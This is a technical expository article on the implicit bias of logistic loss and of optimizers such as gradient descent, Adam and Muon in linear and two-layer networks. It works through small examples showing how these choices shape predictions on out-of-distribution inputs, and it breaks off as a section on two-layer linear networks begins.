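# Implicit bias of logistic loss and gradient descent in two-layer networks, and its effect on predictions outside the training distribution

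## Classifiers, losses and what the training data leave open

Implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others when all of them fit the training data perfectly and the training objective does not distinguish between them. Neural networks usually have far more parameters than training examples, so many different networks fit the same examples. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, points out that most of these networks would do badly on new data, yet gradient-based training tends to find ones that do well. Researchers usually attribute this success to implicit bias.

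Much of the exact theory concerns two-layer networks. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* (Chizat and Bach, 2020) works out which classifier training reaches when such a network is extremely wide. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi, 2020) works out the corresponding result for networks with no nonlinear step between layers. Neither paper studies how the resulting classifier treats inputs unlike the training data, so anyone using a model on such inputs needs other evidence.

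### Scores, losses and gradient descent

A binary classifier sorts inputs into two classes, which most of this literature labels +1 and −1. The input x is a list of numbers, for instance the pixel values of a photograph. The classifier computes a single number f(x), called the score, and predicts the class that matches its sign. In the simplest case, the linear classifier, the score is w·x, the sum of the input numbers after each is multiplied by its own weight. If y is the true label, the product y f(x) is positive exactly when the prediction is right.

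The logistic loss, also known as cross-entropy for two classes, measures how badly the classifier fits the training data. It is log(1 + exp(−y f(x))), averaged or summed over the training examples. For a single example, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, at a score of zero. It falls to 0.31 when y f(x) is 1 and to 0.0067 when y f(x) is 5, and is slightly above 5 for a confident mistake with y f(x) = −5. On the correct side, the loss shrinks like exp(−y f(x)), a property called an exponential tail, and never reaches zero. An example with a loss below ln 2 has a score of the right sign, so a summed training loss below ln 2 guarantees that the classifier gets every training example right. Lyu and Li (2019) start from this threshold in their theorem for logistic loss in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*.

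Gradient descent lowers the training loss L(θ) by changing θ, the vector of all the network's adjustable numbers, in small steps. The gradient ∇L(θ) is the rate at which the loss rises as each number increases, so each step moves in the opposite direction: θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)), where η is the step size. As η shrinks towards zero, the steps approach a smooth curve called gradient flow, which obeys dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Most theorems on implicit bias concern gradient flow because it is easier to analyse, and they describe real training to the extent that its steps are small.

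### The two-layer network

A two-layer ReLU network with m hidden units computes

f(x) = b₁ max(0, a₁·x + c₁) + … + b_m max(0, a_m·x + c_m).

Each term is one hidden unit. The weights a_j set the direction in input space to which the unit responds, c_j shifts the point where the response begins, and b_j sets how much the response adds to or subtracts from the score. The function max(0, ·) is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A hidden unit outputs zero on one side of a flat boundary, and on the other side its output grows linearly with distance from the boundary. The score is therefore piecewise linear, and its outermost pieces extend without limit beyond the training data.

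Doubling every parameter multiplies the output by four. For example, a single unit with a = 1, b = 1 and c = −1 outputs max(0, 3 − 1) = 2 for the input x = 3. After doubling, it outputs 2 · max(0, 6 − 2) = 8. One factor of two comes from the inner weights and the other from the outer weight. This happens in every unit, so the sum is also multiplied by four. A network is called homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its parameters by any α > 0 multiplies its output by α^L, and here L = 2.

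Adding one more adjustable constant to the final score would break the network's homogeneity, because doubling every parameter would quadruple the contribution of the hidden units but only double the constant. According to Vardi, a ReLU network is homogeneous as long as it has no skip connections (links that carry a signal past a layer) and no constants beyond the first hidden layer. This excludes residual networks, a standard design for image recognition, and he describes their implicit bias as poorly understood.

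Because the network is homogeneous, multiplying all its parameters by a positive number never changes the sign of a score. The predictions therefore depend only on the direction of θ, meaning the proportions among its entries.

### Why the weights never settle

Training data are separable if some classifier in the model class labels every example correctly. For linear classifiers, Yun and colleagues require a unit weight vector z and a constant γ > 0 such that y(x·z) ≥ γ for every training example (x, y). The condition is easy to meet for very wide ReLU networks, which Chizat and Bach note can fit any labels provided no two training inputs coincide.

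Suppose the training set has two points in the plane, (2, 1) with label +1 and (−2, −1) with label −1, and a linear classifier's score f(x) is the first coordinate. The classifier gets both points right, with y f(x) = 2 on each, and the logistic loss per example is 0.127. Doubling the weights lowers the loss to 0.018, and multiplying the original weights by ten lowers it to about two billionths. Neither change alters any predicted label, and no multiple is best because a larger one always gives a lower loss.

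Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, turn this observation into a short proof for linear classifiers. Suppose w* separates the data. Moving any finite w slightly in the direction of w* raises y f(x) on every training example, which lowers every term of the loss. The slope of the loss in that direction is therefore never zero, so the loss has no minimum or other stationary point at any finite w. But from any starting point, gradient descent with a small enough step drives the gradient of a smooth loss like this one towards zero. This can happen only if the weights grow without bound while every training score moves ever further to the correct side.

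Once a two-layer network classifies every training example correctly, scaling its parameters by α > 1 also lowers the loss, because it multiplies each positive y f(x) by α². Lyu and Li prove that once the training loss of a homogeneous network falls below a threshold, the loss goes to zero and the parameters diverge.

With squared-error loss, perfect fits exist at finite weights, and gradient descent from zero on an underdetermined linear problem converges to the one with the smallest Euclidean norm. Logistic loss on separable data has no finite minimizer, so the weights cannot converge, but their direction can. For linear classifiers, it converges to the max-margin direction.

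### Margins, norms and three classifiers that agree

Scaling up the weights of any correct classifier increases y f(x), so comparing weight directions requires a fixed norm, which is a measure of the size of the weights. The margin of a classifier is the smallest value of y f(x) over the training set at that fixed norm. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest of them. For the weights (3, −4), these norms are 5, 7 and 4, respectively. A max-margin solution has the largest margin among classifiers of norm at most one. For homogeneous networks of order L, Lyu and Li account for scale by dividing the smallest value of y f(x) by the L-th power of the ℓ2 norm of the parameters, and they call the result the normalized margin.

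Which classifier wins depends on the norm, and the two training points are enough to show it. For weights (w₁, w₂) both points have y f(x) = 2w₁ + w₂. Under the ℓ1 norm the best use of a budget of one is to spend it all on the first coordinate, so the max-margin classifier scores by x₁ alone, with margin 2. Under ℓ2 the weights are proportional to (2, 1) and the margin is √5, about 2.24. Under ℓ∞ both weights can be 1, which gives a margin of 3. (The margins themselves are not comparable across norms.)

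The decision boundaries of the three classifiers are lines through the origin. The ℓ1 boundary is the vertical axis, and the other two lean to the left as they rise, the ℓ∞ boundary more than the ℓ2 one. All three pass between the two training points. The classifiers disagree in the wedges between the lines, which widen with distance from the origin. For example, for inputs with x₂ = 6 and x₁ between −2 and 2, the ℓ1 classifier splits the group in half at x₁ = 0. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ classifiers both assign the whole group to +1, because the contribution from x₂ outweighs any contribution from x₁ in this range. The training data provide no reason to prefer either answer.

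More data do not necessarily remove this freedom. Vardi observes that when the inputs have more coordinates than there are examples, infinitely many directions can label the training set correctly. In *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks*, Bach and Chizat (2021) show a version of this freedom experimentally. They trained a ReLU network with 1,000 hidden units in two ways on each of several random training sets in the plane. When they trained both layers, the boundary between the classes consisted of straight segments with corners. When they froze the inner weights at random values and trained only the outer ones, the boundary was smooth.

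### Inputs unlike the training data

Standard learning theory assumes that a model's new inputs come from the same distribution as its training examples. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) calls test data out-of-distribution (OOD) whenever their joint distribution of inputs and labels differs from that of the training data. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also applies the term to single inputs outside the in-distribution set. The second usage suits a question about one fixed classifier. In this sense, an OOD input is of a kind that the training distribution rarely or never produces.

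The term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) covers several situations. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for each input does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night, when a pedestrian should still be labeled a pedestrian. In other cases, a new class appears or the meaning of a label changes, and the old classifier may have no correct answer to give. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the term OOD does not by itself identify what changed.

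Covariate shift is the cleanest setting for studying implicit bias, because a right answer exists but the training data do not determine it. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024) studies an extreme form of distribution shift, in which part of the input domain is absent from training. The loss contains no term for that part, so the classifier's predictions there are a by-product of how training fit the rest.

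### One-sided predictions

Two classifiers can have the same accuracy on a group of unseen inputs but fail in different ways. Suppose the group has 1,000 members, half from each class. A classifier that guesses at random gets about 500 wrong and assigns about half the inputs to each class. A classifier that always answers +1 also gets 500 wrong, but its predictions are one-sided. Predictions on a group of unseen inputs are one-sided when nearly all of them fall in the same class, whatever the true labels. The natural measure of this is the share of the group that the classifier assigns to each class.

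*Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) offers a companion measure that uses the true labels. It codes the classes as 0 and 1 and averages the prediction minus the label. This average is about zero for the coin-tosser and one half for the constant classifier. The paper defines the measure on the distribution that supplied the training data, but the same formula works for any group of inputs. The two measures disagree when all 1,000 inputs belong to class 1, because a constant answer of 1 is then one-sided but correct, and the average difference is zero.

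Even on a mixed group, the most accurate possible classifier may predict the same class nearly always. Leino and colleagues work out a case in which this happens because three quarters of the examples belong to class 1 and the features carry little information. They also find that classifiers can be needlessly one-sided, even when the training labels are balanced and the inputs come from the training distribution. In their simulations with perfectly balanced classes, many weakly informative features pointed towards class 1. Logistic classifiers trained by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a sample of the data, gave those features too much weight and predicted class 1 too often. The excess shrank as the training set grew.

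Training is not always the cause of one-sided predictions. *Initial Guessing Bias* (2023) analyses untrained networks with random weights and finds that they can assign far more than half of a dataset to one class. In its analysis of networks with one hidden layer, the differences between output nodes that cause this imbalance persist even at infinite width. An experimenter who finds one-sided predictions after training should therefore check the network's predictions before training.

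### Four kinds of evidence

A proof covers every dataset and network that meet its assumptions, but those assumptions are often strong. The most common is unlimited training time. Vardi describes a family of simple linear networks in which stopping training at a loss as small as 10⁻¹⁰ can still give a different solution from the one that the infinite-time theorem predicts, depending on the size of the initial weights.

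Calculations from a theorem give the scores of the classifier it identifies on chosen inputs, such as the points at x₂ = 6 above. Given the theorem, these scores are as certain as the arithmetic. They show that one-sided predictions can happen, and under what conditions. How often real data meet those conditions has to be measured.

In a controlled experiment, researchers plant a known feature in the training set, change it at test time, and see how the predictions change. This isolates the feature's effect, even in networks that no theorem covers. But the experiment supports the finding only for the architectures and datasets tested, and it can be hard to tell whether the implicit bias or something else about the training run produced it.

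Measurements on trained deep networks come closest to the systems people use, but many possible causes vary together in those networks. *Position* (2026) proposes connecting such measurements to theory by using the theorem to predict a signature that should also be visible in complex models, then designing an experiment to look for it. Its example is the normalized margin, which should keep rising after the network fits every training example. Lyu and Li saw this in convolutional networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where the margin was still growing slowly after 10,000 passes through the data. This is decent evidence that the theory describes the training of real networks. But the margin is measured on the training points, so we cannot infer from its growth which side of the boundary an unfamiliar input will fall on.

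## Proofs for linear classifiers: how the loss and the optimizer fix the solution

For linear classifiers, theorems identify the final direction of the weights, which depends on the training points, the loss and the optimizer. That direction determines the sign of the score on every input, including inputs unlike the training data.

An example with a single training point shows how the choice of optimizer can change predictions on new inputs. Suppose the training point is (3, 4) with label +1, and the score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. From zero weights, gradient descent always moves along (3, 4), so up to a positive factor it gives the unseen input (5, −1) a score of 3·5 − 4·1 = +11. Sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount, ends at the direction (1, 1) and gives a score of +4. Coordinate descent, which moves one weight at a time, ends at (0, 1) and gives a score of −1. All three classifiers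 label the training point correctly, but coordinate descent puts the new input in the opposite class from the other two.

### Gradient descent and the ℓ2 margin

The central theorem, by Soudry and colleagues, covers gradient descent on separable data. To shorten the formulas, they multiply each training input by its label, so that w·x_n > 0 means a correct prediction on example n. The loss must be smooth and decreasing with an exponential tail, and the step size must stay below a bound that depends on the data. From any starting weights, gradient descent then follows

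w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector in the ℓ2 norm that satisfies ŵ·x_n ≥ 1 for every n. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset and grows no faster than log log t for the rest. As log t outgrows the remainder, the direction of w(t) converges to the direction of ŵ.

This is the ℓ2 max-margin direction. Dividing a unit vector with margin γ by γ gives a vector of length 1/γ whose smallest training score is 1, so the shortest such vector comes from the unit vector with the largest margin. For the point (3, 4), ŵ is (0.12, 0.16), which has length 1/5, and the margin is 5. The bound on the step size for logistic loss is 0.32.

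The exponential loss exp(−w·x) gives the simplest derivation. Gradient descent moves the weights along

−∇L(w) = Σ exp(−w·x_n) x_n,

so each training point pulls the weights in its own direction with strength exp(−w·x_n). Suppose the weights grow along some fixed direction u, so that w is roughly g·u with g going to infinity. Take one training point with u·x = 1 and another with u·x = 1.5. The second point's pull is exp(−0.5g) times the first's, which is 0.0067 at g = 10 and 0.000045 at g = 20. Late in training, only the margin points, where u·x_n is smallest, still affect the direction. Their contributions add up without limit, so the starting weights and everything that happened early become negligible by comparison. The limiting direction must therefore be a sum of margin points with non-negative coefficients.

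After rescaling so that the smallest training score is 1, this becomes

ŵ = Σ α_n x_n, with α_n ≥ 0, and α_n = 0 wherever ŵ·x_n > 1.

These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the first-order conditions for minimizing the length of w subject to w·x_n ≥ 1. This problem is convex and has exactly one KKT point, the max-margin solution. In nonconvex problems, a point can meet the KKT conditions without being the best solution.

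The sketch assumes that the direction converges. The full proof removes this assumption by substituting ŵ log t + ρ(t) into the update rule. The term ŵ log t changes by about ŵ/t per step, which cancels the leading part of the gradient. Outside some degenerate cases, the leftover terms have a finite sum, so ρ(t) stays bounded.

The single-point example shows where the logarithm comes from. Under gradient flow with exponential loss, the training score s grows at the rate 25·exp(−s), which slows as s rises because the gradient shrinks. Starting from zero, this gives s = log(1 + 25t). The loss exp(−s) is then 1/(1 + 25t), so it falls like 1/t while the weights grow only like log t.

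Soudry and colleagues prove that the same rates hold in general. The training loss falls like 1/t, and the gap between the current margin and the largest possible margin shrinks like 1/log t. For almost every dataset, the error in the direction of the weights also shrinks like 1/log t. They construct an example showing that these rates cannot be improved in general. Halving an error of size 1/log t requires squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million.

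Scores on unseen inputs grow in proportion to those on training points. In the example, the score on (5, −1) is always 11/25 of the training score. When the training score reaches 10, the score on the unseen input is 4.4, which a logistic model converts to a 98.8% probability of class +1. This probability keeps rising with further training, although the training set provides no new information about that input.

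The theorem extends to more than two classes. With cross-entropy loss, gradient descent converges for almost every separable dataset to the multiclass version of the max-margin solution. A constant added to the score acts as a weight on an input that always equals 1, so the norm includes it, whereas the usual support vector machine leaves it out. The theorem also applies directly to a two-layer network if only its outer layer is trained, because the score is then linear in the outputs of the frozen hidden units.

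### Changing the loss

With a single training point (3, 4) and zero starting weights, the choice of loss doesn't change the direction gradient descent takes, because every gradient is a multiple of (3, 4). The loss matters once some training points are easier to classify than others.

Suppose the training set also includes (10, 5) with label +1. The weights (0.12, 0.16) give (10, 5) a score of 2 and (3, 4) a score of 1, so (10, 5) is not a margin point. The logistic solution therefore keeps the direction (3, 4) and still puts (5, −1) in class +1.

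If both points have the target score 1, squared error penalizes a score of 2 as much as a score of 0. The only weights that give both points a score of exactly 1 are (−0.04, 0.28), and they give (5, −1) a score of −0.48. The prediction changes sign because squared error penalizes scores above 1, even when the point is classified correctly.

When there are fewer training points than coordinates, gradient descent on squared error, starting from zero, reaches the exact fit with the smallest norm. This happens because every gradient is a linear combination of the training inputs, so the weights never gain a component orthogonal to all of them. If the initial weights have such a component, training leaves it unchanged, and it affects the direction of the final weights. With logistic loss, the component also stays unchanged, but the weights grow without limit, so the initialization does not affect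 their final direction.

**Polynomial tails.** Suppose the loss falls like 1/u for large scores u. Its slope, and so the pull of each point on the weights, then falls like 1/u². Doubling the weights divides every pull by four but leaves the ratios between them unchanged, so easy points continue to affect the direction of the weights. For (3, 4) and (10, 5), the weights settle near the direction (1.02, 1), where (10, 5) keeps about 22% of the pull of (3, 4) however long training continues. According to Soudry and colleagues, follow-up work by Nacson and others showed that losses with polynomial or heavier tails do not converge to the max-margin solution. The exponential tail therefore singles out the points of smallest margin, which a steadily falling loss does not do on its own.

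**Logit regularization.** Many modern classifiers add a penalty on the scores themselves, also called logits. Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, analyse losses of the form

(1 − α) log(1 + exp(−z)) + α f(z),

where z is the score times the label, f is a convex penalty that treats z and −z alike, and α sets the strength. A common special case is label smoothing, which trains towards a probability slightly below one for the correct class. The penalty gives the loss a minimum at a finite score z*. For label smoothing in their formulation z* equals log(1/α), which is 2.3 at α = 0.1.

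Training then moves the scores towards z* instead of pushing the smallest one upwards. In the example with (3, 4) and (10, 5), both scores can equal z* exactly, so the solution is z* times (−0.04, 0.28). If training runs to the end, the unseen input (5, −1) gets a positive score at α = 0 but a score of −0.48z* for every positive α, so even an arbitrarily weak penalty reverses the prediction.

Beck and colleagues find a similar jump in simulations. They trained classifiers on points scattered around two class centres and compared the learned direction with the true one. The direction changed abruptly between α = 0 and α > 0, then hardly moved as α grew, although the length of the weights kept changing. For Gaussian data, they prove that the direction is Fisher's linear discriminant, Σ⁻¹μ, where μ is the mean of the label-multiplied inputs and Σ is their covariance matrix. This direction minimizes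 the spread of the scores relative to their average. It depends on all the data, whereas the max-margin direction depends only on a few boundary points.

The change can help by reducing the critical number of training examples from two per dimension to one in a model where the useful coordinate has no noise. The exact result requires Gaussian inputs or a quadratic loss. However, the loss is nearly quadratic close to its minimum, so the direction should be roughly right whenever the scores cluster tightly. Max-margin theory does not apply to classifiers trained with label smoothing.

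### Steepest descent in other norms

Gradient descent is one of the steepest descent methods, each of which is defined by a norm. Each method finds the step that lowers the loss most to first order, among all steps of norm at most one, and multiplies it by the step size.

At the training point (3, 4), a small step (a, b) in the weights raises the training score by 3a + 4b. The best step depends on the norm used to limit its size, here to at most 1. Under the ℓ2 norm, the best step is (0.6, 0.8), the direction of gradient descent. Under the ℓ∞ norm, both entries can be 1, so the best step is (1, 1). This is sign descent, which uses only the sign of each entry of the gradient. Under the ℓ1 norm, the absolute values of the entries can sum to at most 1, so the best step is (0, 1), which changes only the coordinate with the larger gradient entry. This is coordinate descent. The gradient never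 changes direction in this example, so each method always steps in the same direction.

The three steps raise the training score by 5, 7 and 4. These are also the largest possible margins under the ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 norms, so each method has found the max-margin solution for its own norm.

Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, prove that on linearly separable data, normalized steepest descent approaches the largest possible margin in the chosen norm. The result holds for any number of training points and classes, and for every entrywise p-norm with p ≥ 1. In the proof, each step lowers the loss by an amount proportional to the largest possible margin, while the norm of the weights grows by at most the step size. The accumulated score divided by the accumulated norm therefore approaches that margin.

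With normalized gradient descent, the margin gap shrinks at a rate of about log t/√t, much faster than the 1/log t of ordinary gradient descent. Ordinary gradient steps shrink with the gradient, which is tiny once the loss is small. Normalization removes this dependence, so the step-size schedule alone sets the length of each step and the weights keep growing quickly.

AdaBoost, which builds a classifier by adding simple rules one at a time, is coordinate descent on the exponential loss. Soudry and colleagues describe earlier work showing that AdaBoost reaches the maximum ℓ1 margin when its steps are small enough.

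The solution also depends on the units of measurement. If the second coordinate is expressed in units ten times larger, the training point becomes (3, 0.4) and the unseen input becomes (5, −0.1). Coordinate descent then puts all its weight on the first coordinate and scores the unseen input at +5 instead of −1, even though neither object has changed. A claim about how an optimizer affects predictions on unfamiliar inputs therefore depends on the scale chosen for each feature.

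### Adam

Adam, one of the most widely used optimizers in deep learning, keeps two running averages for each weight. With g for the current gradient, the updates are

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g,
v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²,
w ← w − η m/(√v + ε),

where every operation applies to each coordinate separately. The numbers β₁ and β₂, both below one, control how quickly old gradients fade. The stability constant ε, typically 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero.

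If the gradient changes slowly, m is close to g and √v is close to the absolute value of g, so their ratio is close to the sign of g. In the single-point example with ε = 0, the factors 3 and 4 cancel exactly, and Adam moves along (1, 1). In *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) prove the general result that Adam reaches the maximum ℓ∞ margin when each step uses the whole training set and ε is zero. They assume that β₁ is at most β₂ and that no entry of the first gradient is zero. For step sizes proportional to t^(−a), the margin gap shrinks fastest when a = 2/3, at a rate of about t^(−1/3). Fan and colleagues extend the result to several classes at the same rate.

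When ε is above zero, the weights converge to a different direction. The gradient goes to zero along with the loss, so ε eventually becomes much larger than √v. The update is then close to ηm/ε, which is gradient descent with momentum, and earlier theorems show that this converges in direction to the ℓ2 solution. Zhang and colleagues set ε to zero because people rarely train long enough to reach that point.

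*On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) analyzes how long full-batch Adam with a small fixed ε takes to start behaving like gradient descent when step sizes are proportional to t^(−a). For a between 1/3 and 1, the updates start to resemble gradient steps after a number of iterations of order (log(1/ε))^(1/(1−a)), which is about 340 before constant factors when a = 1/2 and ε = 10⁻⁸. At that point, the classifier still has a nearly maximal ℓ∞ margin. Its ℓ2 margin rises clearly above that of the ℓ∞ solutions only after a number of iterations that is polynomial in 1/ε. If the step size falls like 1/t, that number is instead exponential in a power of 1/ε.

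A rough calculation for the point (3, 4) shows why the two times are so far apart. Adam moves along (1, 1) until the gradient falls to about 10⁻⁸, which happens when the weights are near (2.8, 2.8). Turning the weights substantially towards (3, 4) requires moving them a similar distance, about 4, in that direction, which would raise the training score by 20. Each extra unit of score makes the gradient e times smaller, so the sum of the step sizes has to grow by a factor of about e²⁰, or 500 million.

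Fan and colleagues observed both phases in an experiment with five classes in 25 dimensions. Between 1,000 and 100,000 iterations, runs with a positive ε first approached the maximum ℓ∞ margin and later drifted towards the maximum ℓ2 margin. The drift began earlier for larger ε, and with ε = 0 the ℓ∞ margin kept improving throughout. So for full-batch Adam with the usual ε, the ℓ∞ result is more useful for describing a finite run, even though the ℓ2 result gives the correct limit.

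The result for full-batch Adam can change with smaller batches, which most practical training uses. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) studies Adam with ε = 0 and one training example per step, taken in a fixed cycle. The result can change because v then averages the squares of the separate examples' gradients, rather than the square of their sum.

For example, two training examples might have gradients 1 and 1 on one coordinate, and 1 and −0.9 on another, where they nearly cancel. The sums are 2 and 0.1. Full-batch Adam divides each sum by its own size, so it moves both coordinates equally. Per-sample Adam in effect divides 2 by √2 and 0.1 by √1.81, which gives 1.41 and 0.07. It therefore keeps much of the information about size that full-batch Adam discards.

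Baek and colleagues prove that per-sample Adam converges to the ℓ2 max-margin solution on some datasets where full-batch Adam converges to the ℓ∞ one. In these datasets, all coordinates of a training input have the same absolute value, though their signs may differ. Per-sample Adam therefore divides every coordinate by the same √v, which does not affect the direction. The theorem assumes that the training loss goes to zero. An experiment on four such points in four dimensions agreed with it.

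For general data, the analysis replaces Adam with an approximation that becomes accurate as β₂ approaches one. If the approximation's direction converges, the limit maximizes the margin under a weighted ℓ2 norm whose weights depend on the margin points. On ten random Gaussian points in 50 dimensions, per-sample Adam ended close to the solution this theory predicts, and not at the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ solution. On another small dataset, it ended at the ℓ∞ solution. With the single point (3, 4), per-sample and full-batch Adam are identical, and both give the direction (1, 1).

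Baek and colleagues also prove that Signum, which takes the sign of a running average of gradients, gets arbitrarily close to the maximum ℓ∞ margin for every batch size if its momentum is close enough to one. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent also keeps its ℓ2 solution at any batch size, according to earlier work they cite. Whether Adam maximizes the ℓ∞ margin, by contrast, depends on the batch size.

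### Muon

Muon is a newer optimizer for weight matrices that has attracted attention for training large language models. In its idealized form, it sets every non-zero singular value of the gradient matrix to one. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches space along its principal directions, and the largest is the matrix's spectral norm. The idealized update is steepest descent under this norm. Fan and colleagues prove that, without momentum, it maximizes the spectral-norm margin.

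The running example carries over to matrices if the training point and the unseen input are diagonal matrices, with entries 3 and 4 for the training point and 5 and −1 for the unseen input. The score is the sum of the products of matching entries in the weight matrix and the input. Exact spectral descent replaces 3 and 4 with 1 and 1, as sign descent does for vectors, so the unseen input scores +4. Ordinary gradient descent keeps 3 and 4, so the unseen input scores +11.

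Computing the exact singular values of a large matrix takes a lot of computation, so practical Muon instead divides the gradient by its Frobenius norm (the ℓ2 norm of all its entries) plus a small constant ε. It then applies a polynomial five times in succession (Newton–Schulz iterations) to push the singular values towards one. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, prove that with a linear classifier on separable data, this version converges to the maximum Frobenius margin solution, as gradient descent does, and not to the spectral limit.

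The reason is similar to the one for Adam. Once the gradient is much smaller than ε, dividing by the norm plus ε leaves a matrix with entries close to zero. The polynomial is almost linear near zero, so applying it five times roughly multiplies the matrix by a constant. The update is then a gradient step plus an error on the order of the squared gradient norm. These errors have a finite sum, so the weights stay within a bounded distance of a gradient descent path. The norm of the weights along that path grows without limit, so the two directions agree in the limit.

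Removing ε does not restore the spectral solution. Wu and colleagues consider a single diagonal training matrix with entries 2 and 1. The ratio of the first entry to the second is 2 in the Frobenius solution and 1 in the spectral solution. With ε = 0 and five iterations of the standard polynomial, Muon's ratio lies between 5/9 and 3/4, so it gives more weight to the smaller training entry. Muon recovers the spectral solution with a different polynomial and a number of iterations that grows like log t during training.

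The result is exact, but it is unclear how far it applies in practice. For logistic loss without momentum, the proof requires a step size of at most 4ε/(R²u), where R is the largest Frobenius norm among the training inputs and u measures how much the polynomial can amplify small singular values. With the default ε of 10⁻⁷, the standard polynomial and an input of norm 5, this bound is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. In simulations with exponential loss and a step size of 0.05, the weights still moved towards the Frobenius direction over 500,000 updates. They turned earlier when ε was larger, but real training runs may end long before the weights turn.

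The theorems cover the following batch sizes and step sizes.

| Method | Examples per step | Step size | Margin that it maximizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent (Soudry and colleagues) | all | constant, below a bound set by the data | ℓ2 |
| Sign descent (Fan and colleagues) | all | about 1/√t | ℓ∞ |
| Coordinate descent (Fan and colleagues) | all | about 1/√t | ℓ1 |
| Adam, ε = 0 (Zhang and colleagues) | all | t^(−a), 0 < a ≤ 1 | ℓ∞ |
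| Adam, small ε > 0 (Fan and Szepesvári) | all | t^(−a), 1/3 < a ≤ 1 | nearly ℓ∞ at first, ℓ2 much later |
| Adam, ε = 0, coordinates of equal size (Baek and colleagues) | one | t^(−a), 2/3 < a ≤ 1 | ℓ2 |
| Signum, momentum near one (Baek and colleagues) | any number | decreasing to zero, with an infinite sum | ℓ∞, to any chosen accuracy |
| Exact spectral descent (Fan and colleagues) | all | about 1/√t | spectral |
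| Muon, fixed iterations and ε > 0 (Wu and colleagues) | all | constant, below a small bound | Frobenius |

### Training that stops early

In practice, training stops after a finite number of steps, which can leave a classifier trained by ordinary gradient descent far from its limit. Suppose training on (3, 4) starts from the weights (−4, 3) instead of zero. These weights are at right angles to the training point, so they give it a score of 0. Gradient descent only adds a growing multiple c of (3, 4) to them, so the starting weights remain part of the total. The score on (5, −1) is −23 + 11c, which turns positive once c exceeds 2.09.

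With logistic loss, gradient flow reaches that value at time 2 × 10²¹, when the training loss is about 2 × 10⁻²³. Double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so the updates would stop changing the stored weights well before then. For any feasible training time, the classifier puts (5, −1) in class −1, although by the theorem the limiting classifier puts it in class +1.

When the starting weights are one tenth as large, at (−0.4, 0.3), the prediction turns positive at time 7.6, or about 75 steps with a step size of 0.1. The loss is still 0.005 at that point. The time needed to overcome the starting weights grows exponentially with their size, so the limit is a much better guide for small starting weights than for large ones.

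Normalized updates also reduce the number of steps before the prediction changes. From the large starting weights (−4, 3), sign descent with step size 0.1/√t changes the prediction after about 870 steps. Normalized gradient descent, which has the same ℓ2 limit as ordinary gradient descent, takes about 2,800.

Soudry and colleagues observed behaviour in deep networks that resembles the linear theory. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 images. By epoch 2,000 (2,000 passes through the data), the network made no training errors and its training loss was 0.0001. By epoch 4,000, the loss had fallen to 0.00003 and the norm of the last layer's weights had grown from 25.9 to 27.5. The error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% at epoch 50 to 8.92% at epoch 2,000, then barely changed, reaching 8.9% at epoch 4,000.

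The loss on held-out images rose from 0.52 to 1.18 over the same period, even as the error rate fell. The linear theory explains why this can happen. If the max-margin classifier gets a held-out example wrong, the score on that example moves further to the wrong side like log t, and its logistic loss grows at the same rate. Soudry and colleagues therefore recommend using the held-out error rate, not the held-out loss, to decide when to stop training. That advice applies to held-out examples from the training distribution. For unfamiliar inputs, the error rate can't be measured unless someone has labelled examples of them.

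With Adam, the stopping time can also determine which margin the classifier nearly maximizes. Fan and Szepesvári note that the late move from the ℓ∞ solution towards the ℓ2 solution can improve or worsen predictions on new data, depending on the data distribution. Two runs with the same data, loss and optimizer can both have perfect training accuracy and still disagree on an unseen input because one ran longer.

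## Proofs for two-layer linear networks: the work of Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi

A linear classifier has one weight per input coordinate, so gradient descent updates the coefficients of the score directly. In a two-layer network, each coefficient comes from products of weights in different layers, and gradient descent updates those weights instead. Yun and colleagues isolate the effect of this change by studying networks without the ReLU. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) describes omitting the ReLU as a common simplification for analyzing training.

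A network without a nonlinear step can only compute scores of the form β·x, however many layers it has. If two such networks learn different coefficients β from the same data with the same loss and optimizer, the difference must come from how their weights combine into β or from the weights' initial values.

### Three architectures for the same functions

Yun and colleagues write every two-layer network of this kind as

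f(x) = v₁ᵀ M(x) v₂,

where v₁ lists the inner weights, v₂ lists the outer weights, and M(x) is a matrix that depends linearly on the input. (Deeper networks need a tensor, an array with one index per layer.) The architecture determines where the input coordinates appear in M(x).

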